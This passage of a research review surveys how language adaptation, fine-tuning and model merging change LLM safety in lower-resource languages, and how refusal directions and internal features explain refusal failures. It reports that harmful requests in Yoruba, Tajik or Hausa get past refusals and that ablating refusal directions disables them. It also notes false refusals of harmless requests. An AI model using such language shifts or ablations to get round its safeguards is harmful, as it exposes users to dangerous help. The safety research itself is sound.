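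Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) provide the best before-and-after figures for lower-resource languages in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*. They continued the pretraining of OLMo 2 Instruct, an open chat model, on 200 million tokens of Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa or Igbo, then ran a set of English safety tests scored from 0 to 1. Averaged over the five languages, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.851 to 0.797 and the 13-billion-parameter model's from 0.821 to 0.737. A separate run with only 20 million tokens of Igbo lowered the smaller model's score to 0.835.

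Most of this loss was avoidable. Before the language training, the researchers ran 500 English instruction examples through the model and scored each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of the signal reaching it. They added up the scores in each column of weights, froze the highest-scoring half of the columns and trained the rest. The safety scores stayed at 0.850 and 0.805. The smaller model also learned the new languages slightly better than it did with full training. Its reading comprehension score rose from 0.334 to 0.403, compared with 0.393 after full training. So a developer can preserve English safety during language training without using any safety data. But these tests were all in English, so they do not show whether the adapted models refuse harmful requests in Hausa.

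An earlier study by the same group did test safety in the new languages, and most scores went up. In *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) adapted Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to seven languages, including Amharic, Burmese and Sinhala. They added new tokens to the vocabulary and trained only the outermost parts of each model. Both models improved on two tests of hateful language. On TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, Qwen2.5 improved, but Llama 3.1's score fell by 14 points.

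None of these tests measures refusals. The two tests of hateful language check whether a model assigns a higher probability to a harmless sentence than to a harmful one, and its scores may improve simply because it has become better at Amharic. A model could improve on both tests and still answer a request for help with a crime. The results do show that language training can improve some safety-related behaviour in that language, which English tests would not detect.

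Lemofouet and colleagues also cite Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), who found that fine-tuning a model on new or synthetic languages can make it less safe even when the data are harmless.

### A thousand harmless examples in nine languages

Instruction tuning uses far less text than continued pretraining but can change safety more. For *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 harmless English examples with Gemini's help and translated them into eight languages. They fine-tuned six small chat models on each version and tested them with 440 harmful requests in both English and the fine-tuning language. Native speakers had reviewed the translated requests. The table shows how often three of the models complied before and after fine-tuning in three of the languages.

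| Model | Fine-tuning language | Requests in English | Requests in the fine-tuning language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | Same |
| | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | Same |
| | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | Same |
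| | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

Training on the same harmless content made Gemma much less safe and Qwen apparently safer. But Qwen also complied less with harmless requests afterwards, so part of its apparent improvement probably came from the model breaking down. Llama became less safe in English after Hindi training but complied less often in Hindi.

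The training settings were aggressive, but gentler ones still raised Gemma's compliance in Portuguese to 42.5%. Among larger models trained with the gentler settings, Llama 3.1 8B became more compliant in English after training in either English or Hindi, while two Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters became less compliant. Changes in exam scores did not reliably predict changes in safety.

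Testing a model only in English after language training can completely miss the damage to its safety. After training in another language, the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma generally complied with fewer harmful requests in English, but in Portuguese it complied with four times as many as before.

The study provides less evidence about lower-resource languages. Every model already officially supported all nine languages, and only Irish falls below class 3 on Joshi and colleagues' scale. Irish was the only language in which training did not sharply raise Gemma 3 1B's compliance, but a native speaker who checked some of the Irish training examples found 17% of them inaccurate. A thousand examples also cannot teach a model much of a language. The experiment therefore shows how sensitive safety is to later training in different languages, but not how learning a language properly affects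 it.

### Task vectors and layer-wise swapping

A developer can also train language and safety separately and merge the results. The difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and its base model's is called a task vector. Safety training produces a safety vector, and language training produces a language vector. The simplest way to merge them is to scale the vectors and add them to the base model, as Zamir and colleagues did for Chichewa and Māori. The idea goes back at least to *Chat Vector* (2023), which took the difference between a chat model and its base and added it to a model with continued pretraining in another language. The resulting model was less toxic than one given continued pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) added a safety vector to models that had become less safe during later training, some of it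 in Chinese and Hindi. The unsafe-response rate fell from 18.6% to 5.1% where that training had changed only a small set of parameters, and from 9.2% to 1.5% where it had changed all of them.

Simple addition applies both sets of changes everywhere, and they can conflict. Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, instead decide layer by layer. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which processes the output of the one below. Their method works as follows:

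1. Compute the safety and language vectors from two fine-tuned versions of the same model.
2. For each layer, divide the size of the change by the size of the base model's weights in that layer.
3. Convert these numbers into shares of each version's total change, so that a version that changed more overall does not win every layer.
4. Compare the two shares. If the safety model's share is larger by more than 0.1 percentage points, take the layer from the safety model. If the language model's share is larger by more than that, take it from the language model. Otherwise, average the two.
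5. Stack the chosen layers into one model, with no further training.

In a model with 32 layers, each layer accounts for about 3.1% of the total change on average. Suppose layer 15 accounts for 3.6% of the safety model's total change and 3.0% of the language model's. The difference is 0.6 points, so the merged model takes this layer from the safety model and discards whatever the language model had learned there. If the shares were 3.10% and 3.05%, the merged layer would be the average of the two models' layers.

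This can work if language training and safety training change different layers of the model. For Korean, language training mostly changed the bottom and top layers, while safety training mostly changed the middle ones. The pattern was less clear for Bengali and Swahili.

### Shin and Hwang's experiment

Shin and Hwang compared language training, safety training and combinations of the two in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, which had both already had safety training from their developers. For each model, they made several versions:

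- a language-only version for each of Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, trained on 70,000 to 80,000 instruction examples
- a safety-only version, trained on about 2,000 English safety examples
- a mixed version for each language, trained on the language and safety data together
- merged versions, made from the language-only and safety-only ones

They tested all of these on the 315 harmful requests in MultiJail, using two automated judges, Google's Gemma 3 27B and the guard model Qwen3Guard. The table gives unsafe-response rates averaged over the four languages.

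| Version | Llama, Gemma judge | Llama, Qwen3Guard | Qwen3, Gemma judge | Qwen3, Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.0% | 32.6% | 41.4% | 22.2% |
| Language only | 53.9% | 37.8% | 51.9% | 32.3% |
| English safety only | 24.2% | 16.0% | 41.3% | 21.6% |
| Mixed | 38.7% | 26.0% | 42.7% | 25.8% |
| Layer-wise swapping | 31.4% | 18.7% | 38.1% | 21.5% |

In Llama, language training made the model less safe, and adding a small amount of English safety data more than reversed the loss. Merging did better than mixing, and safety training alone did best. In Qwen3, English safety training hardly changed the average. The pattern is less consistent in the rates for individual languages, which come from the Gemma judge.

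| Model and version | Korean | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, starting model | 37.8% | 42.8% | 55.9% | 47.4% |
| Llama, language only | 57.9% | 50.0% | 58.5% | 49.3% |
| Llama, English safety only | 11.8% | 20.0% | 33.4% | 31.5% |
| Llama, mixed | 37.1% | 32.7% | 42.6% | 42.2% |
| Llama, layer-wise swapping | 12.8% | 31.2% | 48.8% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3, starting model | 10.7% | 32.0% | 72.9% | 50.0% |
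| Qwen3, language only | 44.6% | 36.8% | 73.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3, English safety only | 6.6% | 31.5% | 75.8% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3, mixed | 11.4% | 34.0% | 73.0% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3, layer-wise swapping | 6.4% | 26.3% | 74.3% | 45.5% |

Most of the damage to safety from language training was in Korean, a class 4 language with plenty of text. In the other three languages, the average rose by only about four points in Llama and three in Qwen3. When measured with Qwen3Guard, Llama's rise in those three languages was less than one point.

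The training settings may explain part of this. For Llama, Shin and Hwang used a learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) six times as high for Korean as for Bengali and Telugu, and ten times as high as for Swahili. But for Qwen3 they used the same rate for Korean, Bengali and Telugu, and the Korean figure still rose by 34 points. Qwen3 was already good at refusing harmful requests in Korean, so its safety had further to fall. The training examples also came from different collections in each language.

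The language training also did not make either model clearly better at the languages. Llama's average fell from 37.3% to 35.3% on a multilingual exam and from 51.5% to 48.8% on maths problems, but rose from 55.1% to 56.3% on reading comprehension. (The paper gives the starting average for reading comprehension as 50.1%, but its four scores average 55.1%.) Qwen3's averages changed by at most one point. The experiment therefore shows what instruction data in a language can do to safety, but provides little evidence about what happens when a model learns a language. By these scores, a developer who wanted both safety and competence could have skipped the language training and used only the English safety data.

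Part of the safety-only version's success may come from refusing too much. Shin and Hwang did not measure false refusals, and exam and maths questions would not reveal them.

### Korean and Swahili in Qwen3

English safety training lowered Qwen3's unsafe-response rate in Korean from 10.7% to 6.6%. In Swahili, the rate rose from 72.9% to 75.8%. That increase is only about nine requests out of 315, small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the training helped in Swahili.

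The Swahili rates are very uncertain. Qwen3Guard put the starting rate at 27.2%, while the Gemma judge had put it at 72.9%. To check the judges, Shin and Hwang had people label answers to 50 requests per language, working from Korean translations. Qwen3Guard matched the human labels on every Korean answer but on only 70% of the Swahili ones. The Gemma judge matched them on 88% of the Korean answers and 64% of the Swahili ones, and 64% is not far above guessing when there are only two labels.

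Qwen3 may therefore be dangerous in Swahili, or it may mostly write answers that the judges misclassify. English safety data did not help by either judge's measure, since the rate measured by Qwen3Guard also rose, to 31.4%. None of the six merging methods Shin and Hwang tried made a real difference either. With all six, the Swahili rate measured by the Gemma judge stayed between 73.0% and 77.5%.

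Language competence explains some of the differences between languages. In both models, English safety training reduced the rate of unsafe responses, as judged by Gemma, by a larger proportion in languages with higher starting reading scores. In Llama, the rate fell by 69% in Korean, 53% in Bengali, 40% in Swahili and 34% in Telugu. Starting reading scores followed the same order, from 68.1% in Korean to 47.2% in Telugu. The match is not exact, because Qwen3Guard's figures show a larger fall in Telugu than in Swahili.

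Language competence does not explain why English safety training transferred differently in the two models. Qwen3 read Telugu about as well as Llama read Korean (67.7% and 68.1%), but the training did not make it safer in Telugu. Llama read Swahili slightly worse than Qwen3 did, yet became much safer in Swahili. A model's earlier training may affect transfer as much as its competence in the language, so developers cannot assume that a method that worked on Llama will work on Qwen3.

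### Mixing safety data in, or merging afterwards

Layer-wise swapping beat joint training on average in both models, but in Llama its advantage came mostly from Korean, where the rate was 12.8% with swapping and 37.1% with joint training. Over the other three languages, the rate averaged 37.5% with swapping and 39.2% with joint training. Both judges rated the mixed version safer in Swahili.

The comparison is also uneven, because merging gave the safety data much more influence. Safety examples made up less than 3% of the data in the mixed version, while the merged version took layers from a model trained only on safety examples, at a higher learning rate than any of the language models. A mixture with more safety examples, or with the same examples repeated, might have done as well as merging.

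*Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) reports a better-balanced comparison on Cohere's Aya 23 8B, with safety data in all six test languages. About 15% of the data mixture was safety data. The merged versions combined a model trained only on safety data with one trained only on general data. The table shows how much each method reduced harmful answers compared with the starting model.

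| Method | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| General data only | 41.4% | 39.2% |
| Mixed | 56.6% | 54.7% |
| Linear merging | 49.1% | 48.6% |
| SLERP | 58.2% | 57.8% |
| TIES | 45.2% | 65.1% |
| DARE-TIES | 56.1% | 55.9% |
| Safety data only | 64.4% | 68.2% |

Linear merging is a weighted average, and the other three merging methods use more elaborate rules. Aakanksha and colleagues conclude that merging outperforms mixing, but on safety it won only four of the eight comparisons. SLERP, the best all-round method, gained one to three points over mixing and also gave better general answers. They searched for the best merging settings but used one standard mixture as the baseline, which favours merging. The languages were English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Arabic and Russian, so the results may not hold for Swahili.

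Training on general data alone made Aya 23 safer, whereas training on harmless maths data had made Llama 2 much less safe. Aya 23 had not been trained specifically for safety, so it had little safe behaviour to lose. Later training is therefore mainly a risk for developers who start with a model that already reliably refuses harmful requests.

For a model of that kind, keeping some safety data in the later training can work better than merging. Alssum and colleagues repeated their maths training with 250 of the original safety examples mixed in, and also penalised the model for drifting from its earlier output on them. The unsafe-response rate was 0.5%, compared with 66.0% after ordinary training and 16.0% after merging the safety and maths models. Replaying the safety examples lowered the maths score from 24.8% to 22.0%.

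Replaying examples also increased false refusals. In a harder version of the experiment, where a tenth of the training data was harmful, the model with replayed examples refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with 1.3% after ordinary training. A developer who tries this in Swahili would have to check for false refusals in Swahili as well.

All the data and tests in that experiment were in English. Shin and Hwang's mixed version also included a few safety examples among many others, but its safety examples were in English while its language data and tests were in Korean, Bengali, Swahili or Telugu. They never tried safety examples in those four languages. This gap matters because people who favor joint development usually want speakers of the language to write both the safety examples and the language data.

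The Aya team's earlier experiment suggests that the language of safety examples may matter more than their share of the data. Safety examples made up about the same share of both teams' training mixtures. The Aya team's mixture had safety examples in every language it covered, and these removed most of the harmful answers in Zulu. In Shin and Hwang's mixed version of Llama, the rate of harmful answers in Swahili fell only from 55.9% to 42.6%. The two studies used different models, judges and tests, so the comparison is rough. Repeating Shin and Hwang's mixed training with 2,000 Swahili safety examples would test this directly.

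Shin and Hwang also did not train any version on language first and safety second. Their language-only version had the opposite order, because Meta and Alibaba had already safety-trained the original models. Its results show that language training can damage earlier safety training, which is a reason to retest safety afterwards, but they cannot show whether safety training works less well when it comes last.

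## What the models' internal states show

When a model answers a harmful request in Tajik, it may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised the harm and answered anyway. If it missed the harm because its Tajik is too weak, improving its Tajik should make it safer without any Tajik safety data. If it recognised the harm and still didn't refuse, better Tajik won't fix the problem, and the developer has to work on safety separately. The answer looks the same in both cases, so researchers distinguish recognition failures from refusal failures by examining the numbers inside the model as it reads the request.

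### How researchers compute a refusal direction

Each layer of a model turns the text it has read so far into a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers record this internal state at the end of a request, just before the model starts to answer. They do this for many harmful and harmless requests, average each group, and subtract one average from the other:

refusal direction = average state on harmful requests − average state on harmless requests

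Suppose a state had only two numbers, with an average of (4, 3) for harmful requests and (1, −1) for harmless ones. The refusal direction is the difference between these averages, (3, 4), which has length 5. To score a new request, researchers multiply its state by the direction, number by number, add the results and divide by the length. The harmful average scores (4×3 + 3×4)/5 = 4.8, and the harmless average scores −0.2. A request with the state (2, 1) scores 2.0, slightly closer to the harmless average.

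Researchers can also add a multiple of the direction to the model's internal state as it runs, which usually makes the model refuse more. This tests whether the direction causes refusal, whereas a score only shows that the two occur together.

The name "refusal direction" is a little misleading, because the formula uses the requests, not the model's refusals. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) computes essentially the same difference and calls it a harmfulness direction. A high score could therefore mean that the model has detected harm, is about to refuse, or both.

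### Nearly parallel directions in 14 languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) computed refusal directions in 14 languages, of which only Yoruba is clearly lower-resource. They machine-translated lists of English requests and tested three open models from 2024 on 572 harmful requests per language.

Within each model, the directions for different languages were nearly parallel, so harmful requests shift the internal state in much the same way in Thai as in English. Weakening the English direction made the models refuse far less in other languages too, which suggests that refusals in all these languages depend on a shared signal. Strengthening the English direction in Gemma 2 9B cut compliance with harmful requests to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

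Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between languages to poor separation of harmful from harmless requests outside English, which would be a recognition failure. They measure separation with the silhouette score. For each request, let a be the average distance from its state to the others in its own group, and b the average distance to those in the other group:

silhouette score = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

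If a is 6 and b is 8, the score is 0.25. An average near 1 means the two groups are tight and far apart, and an average near 0 means they overlap. The table gives each model's compliance with harmful requests, followed by its separation score.

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9%, 0.50 | 3.5%, 0.22 | 11.9%, 0.23 | 10.0%, 0.24 | 82.9%, 0.32 |
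| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6%, 0.39 | 13.5%, 0.24 | 14.9%, 0.20 | 21.0%, 0.21 | 74.0%, 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4%, 0.31 | 1.4%, 0.29 | 3.1%, 0.28 | 4.5%, 0.28 | 56.6%, 0.23 |

Every model separated the two groups best in English, as we would expect if the problem were a failure to recognise harm. But Llama separated them better in Yoruba than in German, even though it complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues explain that the Yoruba states form compact groups, which raises the silhouette score even when the groups are close together. If so, the score is a poor measure of whether a model recognises harm.

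The measurements also come from the layer where the direction has the most effect on refusal. A model could register harm in an earlier layer and lose the signal before this one, so weak separation at that layer does not rule out a refusal failure.

The evidence for parallel directions is also limited because Wang and colleagues dropped the harmful requests that the model showed no sign of refusing before they computed each direction. This probably removed many of the most important requests in Yoruba. Poor translation may also explain part of the Yoruba result. After translation into Yoruba and back, the requests scored 72 out of 100 for similarity of meaning to the originals, compared with 82 to 91 for ten other languages.

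### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

In October 2026, Ivanova repeated the procedure in three more languages with little text, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a larger model from the same 2024 family. The table shows compliance with harmful requests before and after strengthening the English direction, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where Ivanova calculated them.

| Language | Complied | After strengthening | Separation score |
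|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | – | 0.356 (0.345–0.377) |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 (0.155–0.195) |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | – | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 (0.061–0.082) |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 (0.045–0.061) |

This model refused least in the languages with the weakest separation, although Tajik and Bashkir swap places between the two rankings. This pattern supports the idea of a recognition failure, but it is a correlation across five languages in one model. The Yoruba score is also far below the 0.29 that Wang and colleagues found in the smaller Qwen model, so a separation score from one model is a poor guide to the score in another.

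The Belarusian direction was close to parallel with the English one, while the Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba directions diverged from it. At the layer Ivanova used for English, the Bashkir direction had a cosine similarity of about −0.01 with the English one, which means the two were nearly at right angles (1 would mean the same direction and −1 opposite directions). The match improved in later layers for Bashkir and in earlier ones for Tajik. The model may therefore represent harm in these two languages at a different depth than in English, in which case a test at a single layer would miss it.

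Strengthening the English direction nearly eliminated compliance in Belarusian but only halved it in Bashkir and Tajik. For about half the Tajik requests, the rest of the model could evidently turn a stronger signal into a refusal. For the other half, either it could not use the signal or the signal was added at the wrong layer. Ivanova reports the effect only on harmful requests, so the strengthened model may also have refused harmless ones.

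The figures are also uncertain because some of the Tajik answers counted as compliance may be nonsense, and because Ivanova was least able to check the Bashkir translations. A Russian speaker can recognise many loanwords in Bashkir but cannot follow its grammar.

### Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

All of these requests were originally written in English. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, from August 2026, adds requests worded as local speakers would put them. Its dataset, LoDNA, extends the English collection Do-Not-Answer to Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations to produce a literal version of each request, then rewrote it as a localised prompt with the same harmful intent.

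The researchers computed a direction from the harmful and harmless requests in each language and asked how much of the English direction it contained:

retained component = 100 × (English direction · target direction) / (English direction · English direction)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. If the English direction is (3, 4) and the Hausa one is (1, −0.5), the retained component is 100 × (3 − 2)/(9 + 16), or 4%. A negative value means that harm in Hausa shifts the state partly in the opposite direction from harm in English. The table gives the percentages for literal prompts first, then localised ones.

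| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.7, 2.4 | −0.6, −2.9 | 2.1, 1.9 | −7.4, −7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8, 4.9 | −1.6, −3.7 | −7.4, −7.6 | 27.3, 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.6, 6.6 | 1.0, −2.2 | −1.2, 0.5 | −1.1, −2.3 |

Eleven of the 12 combinations of language and model retained less than 10%. The exception was Swahili in Llama, which retained about 27%. Native speakers also found that Llama refused harmful requests comparatively well in Swahili. The other two models show no such effect, so the cause is not simply that Swahili is easier to learn.

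Localising the prompts lowered the figure in 10 of the 12 combinations, but never by much more than three percentage points. Nearly all of the loss was already present in the literal translations, so by this measure the switch from English to Hausa matters far more than the difference between translated Hausa and the way Hausa speakers write.

The choice of harmless text weakens these results considerably. The harmless English examples came from a collection of prompts for safety research, the Twi ones from a collection of translated sentences, and the rest from two other sources. Subtracting the harmless average therefore removes different things in each language, and differences in topic or format could outweigh the effect of harm. The same problem affects the finding that literal and localised directions are almost identical, with cosine similarities of 0.95 or higher. Both directions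 are calculated by subtracting the same harmless average, so they would look alike if that average was unusual, regardless of how the model processed the local wording.

The researchers also measured how likely the models were to begin their answers with one of several standard refusal phrases. The average was about 1%. This doesn't show that the models failed to refuse in over 98.8% of cases, as the researchers interpret it, because a model can refuse in many other words. Hausa had the highest probability, at 3.6% for literal prompts, compared with 0.2% for Swahili, even though Hausa retained almost nothing of the English direction.

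Native speakers who read the answers found many failures that had little to do with safety. Mistral's Amharic often consisted of strings that were not words. Qwen2.5 answered some Amharic questions in Chinese. It also misidentified some Twi questions as Wolof and answered them in French. A model that makes this error is unlikely to have detected a threat in the question.

The native speakers also assessed AfriqueQwen, an 8-billion-parameter model with continued pretraining on African languages and no safety training. It was relatively strong in Hausa and Swahili but weak in Twi and Amharic. In Twi, it copied the question or inserted Bible verses. Its English was good, but it often answered harmful English requests directly, as one would expect without safety training. This shows that competence alone does not produce refusals, but not whether a model's existing English refusals would start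 to work in Hausa as it learned the language.

The paper presents one of Mistral's Swahili answers as clear evidence of a refusal failure, saying that the model understood a harmful request and complied in coherent Swahili. But according to the note printed with the example, the model did not understand the literal request and only partly understood the localised one. The example therefore cannot show whether the model failed to refuse or failed to understand.

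The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and covers only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They also warn that the tokeniser breaks Amharic into so many fragments that it may distort the internal states before any safety processing begins. They had no comparison language with moderate resources and known safety training, which would have helped them tell whether safety training had failed to transfer to a language or the models had never had any in that language.

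### When safety and language share the same features

A refusal direction reduces everything about harm to a single line. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (August 2026) used a finer tool, a sparse autoencoder, which is a separate network that rewrites an internal state as a combination of a few "features" chosen from many thousands. They looked for features that predict harmful answers, predict safe answers, or identify the language of the request. They then measured how closely the safety and language features pointed the same way, which they call entanglement.

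Features linked to harmful answers overlapped substantially with language features in the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, where the safety signal was strongest, but were largely separate in Gemma 2 9B. Where the features overlap, changing one set may also affect the other. The table shows what happened when Upadhyaya and Sikdar suppressed five harm-related features while the models answered in Hindi.

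| Model | Overlap with Hindi features | Harmful answers | Fully fluent answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 | 27.2% → 8.2% | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.54 | 50.9% → 19.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.04 | 10.9% → 7.5% | 95.4% |

Llama and Qwen gave far fewer harmful answers, but they also drifted out of Hindi and wrote less fluently. Some of the apparent gain in safety may come from this worse output, because the judges were told to count incoherent answers as safe.

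A second test shows the interference more clearly. In Qwen, Upadhyaya and Sikdar replaced harm features taken from Vietnamese with ones from Chinese and suppressed the Vietnamese features linked to safe answers. Harmful answers fell from 19.6% to 15.6%, but the share of output in Vietnamese dropped by 61 percentage points. When they repeated the test with features that had little overlap with either language, the output stayed in Vietnamese and harmful answers fell less, to 17.2%.

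Safety and language can therefore interfere with each other inside a model, by an amount that varies between models. This interference may help explain why English-only refusal training made a small Llama model answer in the wrong language. It is also a reason to check language quality after every safety change, whatever the order of training.

The study provides less evidence on whether refusals are harder to transfer between languages than recognition of harm. Upadhyaya and Sikdar conclude that they are, because features linked to safe answers depend more on language in Llama and Qwen than features linked to harm do. But they also report that, near the output of both models, languages share the safe-answer features more than the harm-related ones. All eight languages in the study, including Hindi, Indonesian and Vietnamese, have far more text than Hausa or Twi, and the study did not examine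 models while they were learning a language.

### Evidence that models register harm and do not refuse

The most direct case for a refusal failure comes from Aziz and colleagues, who extended Wang and colleagues' translated requests to 23 languages in June 2026. They tested the same three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in seven medium-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource languages (Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba).

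The harmfulness scores still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues computed one direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in all the others. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC is 0.5 for random scoring and 1 for perfect ranking. Most languages were above 0.85, and even the worst were well above chance.

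The scores shifted downward in the low-resource languages. Suppose a model refuses when a request scores above 3, and in English harmful requests average 4.8 and harmless ones −0.2. If the averages in Khmer are 2.5 and −1.5, the scores still separate the two groups, but most harmful requests score too low to trigger a refusal. Consistent with this, Aziz and colleagues had to add more of the direction in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones before refusals peaked.

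These results seem to contradict the tiny or negative retained components for Amharic in Llama and Qwen and for Swahili in Qwen, since both studies used the same versions of these models. The choice of harmless text probably explains much of the difference. Aziz and colleagues translated their harmless requests from the same English list into every language, so their subtraction uses the same harmless content in each one.

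The experiment with added directions shows causally that a model can refuse in Khmer when the signal is strong enough, but it does not show why the signal was weak. A model that only half understood the request would also produce a weak signal. Requests that the model still answers after the boost are better evidence of a refusal failure. Aziz and colleagues used the direction to repair the models, then sorted the remaining failures to refuse harmful requests by cause. In Qwen, 68% of these failures were requests that their classifier had correctly marked as harmful but that the model answered despite the boost. In Gemma the figure was 6%, and the classifier had missed the harm in the other 94%. Llama was evenly split. The same gap in behaviour can therefore have different causes in different models.

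The refusal rates depend on the judge. Aziz and colleagues report that Gemma refused 66.6% of harmful requests in Yoruba, while Wang and colleagues' figures imply 43.4% for the same model and language. Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as their judge and found that it was more likely to label a non-refusal as a refusal than to miss a refusal.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

A more serious objection is that most of the harmless requests came from a list of everyday instructions, which differ from requests about crime in topic and vocabulary as well as in harm. A model could tell the two lists apart in Amharic from crime-related words alone.

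*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (September 2026) tested this with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The researchers trained a classifier on a model's internal states in English and applied it to nine other languages. On the harmless look-alikes, the classifier's AUC fell by less than 0.04 in high-resource languages and by 0.20 to 0.42 in low-resource ones. A drop of 0.42 would take an almost perfect classifier close to guessing.

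This is the strongest evidence for a recognition failure because it concerns whether the model represents the purpose of a request. Like the other evidence, it is correlational. An English classifier can also fail because the model represents harm differently in Amharic, as Ivanova's shift between layers hints. Still, the evidence weakens the claim that these models recognise harm but fail to act on it.

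*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, August 2026) avoided most of this problem by pairing each malicious request with a closely matched harmless one. It studied Sarvam-30B, a model that the Indian company Sarvam AI built for English and the major Indian languages. In the middle layers, the harm directions for Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam had cosine similarities of about 0.90 with the English one. The change that accompanies a refusal came in later layers and was almost at right angles to the harm direction. By the final layer, the parts of the network most associated with harm in English hardly overlapped with those for the Indian languages.

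Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the safety gap is not a failure to detect harm. When they strengthened the harm direction at every step of the answer, the model refused 65% of the malicious requests it had previously answered and only 4% of the harmless ones. A random change of the same size made it refuse about 13% of the malicious requests. The harm signal can therefore cause refusals in these languages, but at its normal strength it often does not.

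Detection was weaker in the Indian languages than in English, however. The harm direction was only about 60% to 67% as long, and a classifier was about seven points less accurate. Sarvam-30B also writes out its reasoning before it answers, mostly in English even when the request is in Tamil. This may partly explain why it recognises harm in Tamil, and models that don't reason in English may do worse. The developer also built the model for these languages, so the result is a guide to languages that a model knows fairly well, not to languages like Twi or Bashkir.

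### What more language training could fix

Behavioural evidence suggests that the type of failure changes with competence. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave models a harmful request and the address of a web page that would help with it. They compared English with Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. For each model, they used only requests for which it had fetched the page in English. In four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.9% in English to between 52.5% and 67.4% in the other languages, mainly because the models failed to understand some requests. In four stronger commercial models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, the share rose from 45.2% in English to between 66.0% and 83.9% in the other languages.

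Poor language ability partly kept the weaker models from giving harmful help, while the stronger ones understood enough to be useful and refused less than in English. This pattern fits a refusal failure in the stronger models, but it is only an association. The web page was in English and already contained harmful help, so a model could have passed it on without fully understanding a request in Igbo.

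A model learning a language may therefore fail in both ways. At first it cannot distinguish a threat from an ordinary question. Once it can, it may still not refuse, because nothing in the language training connected recognizing a threat to refusing it. Toxicity training transferred best to languages a model represented much like English, which suggests that better language training helps make this connection, but the Sarvam result suggests that it is not enough on its own.

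The most useful test would follow one model as it learns a language, and none of these studies did that. A developer adapting a safety-trained model to Hausa could save copies of it at several stages, before adding any Hausa safety data. For each copy, Hausa speakers would check whether the model understands a set of harmful requests and harmless look-alikes, whether its internal states separate the two, and how many of each it refuses. If refusals of the harmful requests rise along with separation, language training is extending the model's safety training to Hausa. If separation improves but those refusals do not rise, the developer needs safety examples in Hausa and can start using them as soon as the model understands them.

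## Local harms and wrongful refusals

Suppose cross-lingual safety transfer were perfect, so that a model treated every request in Hausa exactly as it treats the English translation. It would still miss harms that its English training never covered, such as a Hausa insult with no English equivalent. It would also repeat in Hausa every wrongful refusal it makes in English. Better transfer can't fix either problem, because both come from what the model classifies as harmful.

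### Harms recognised everywhere and harms that depend on place

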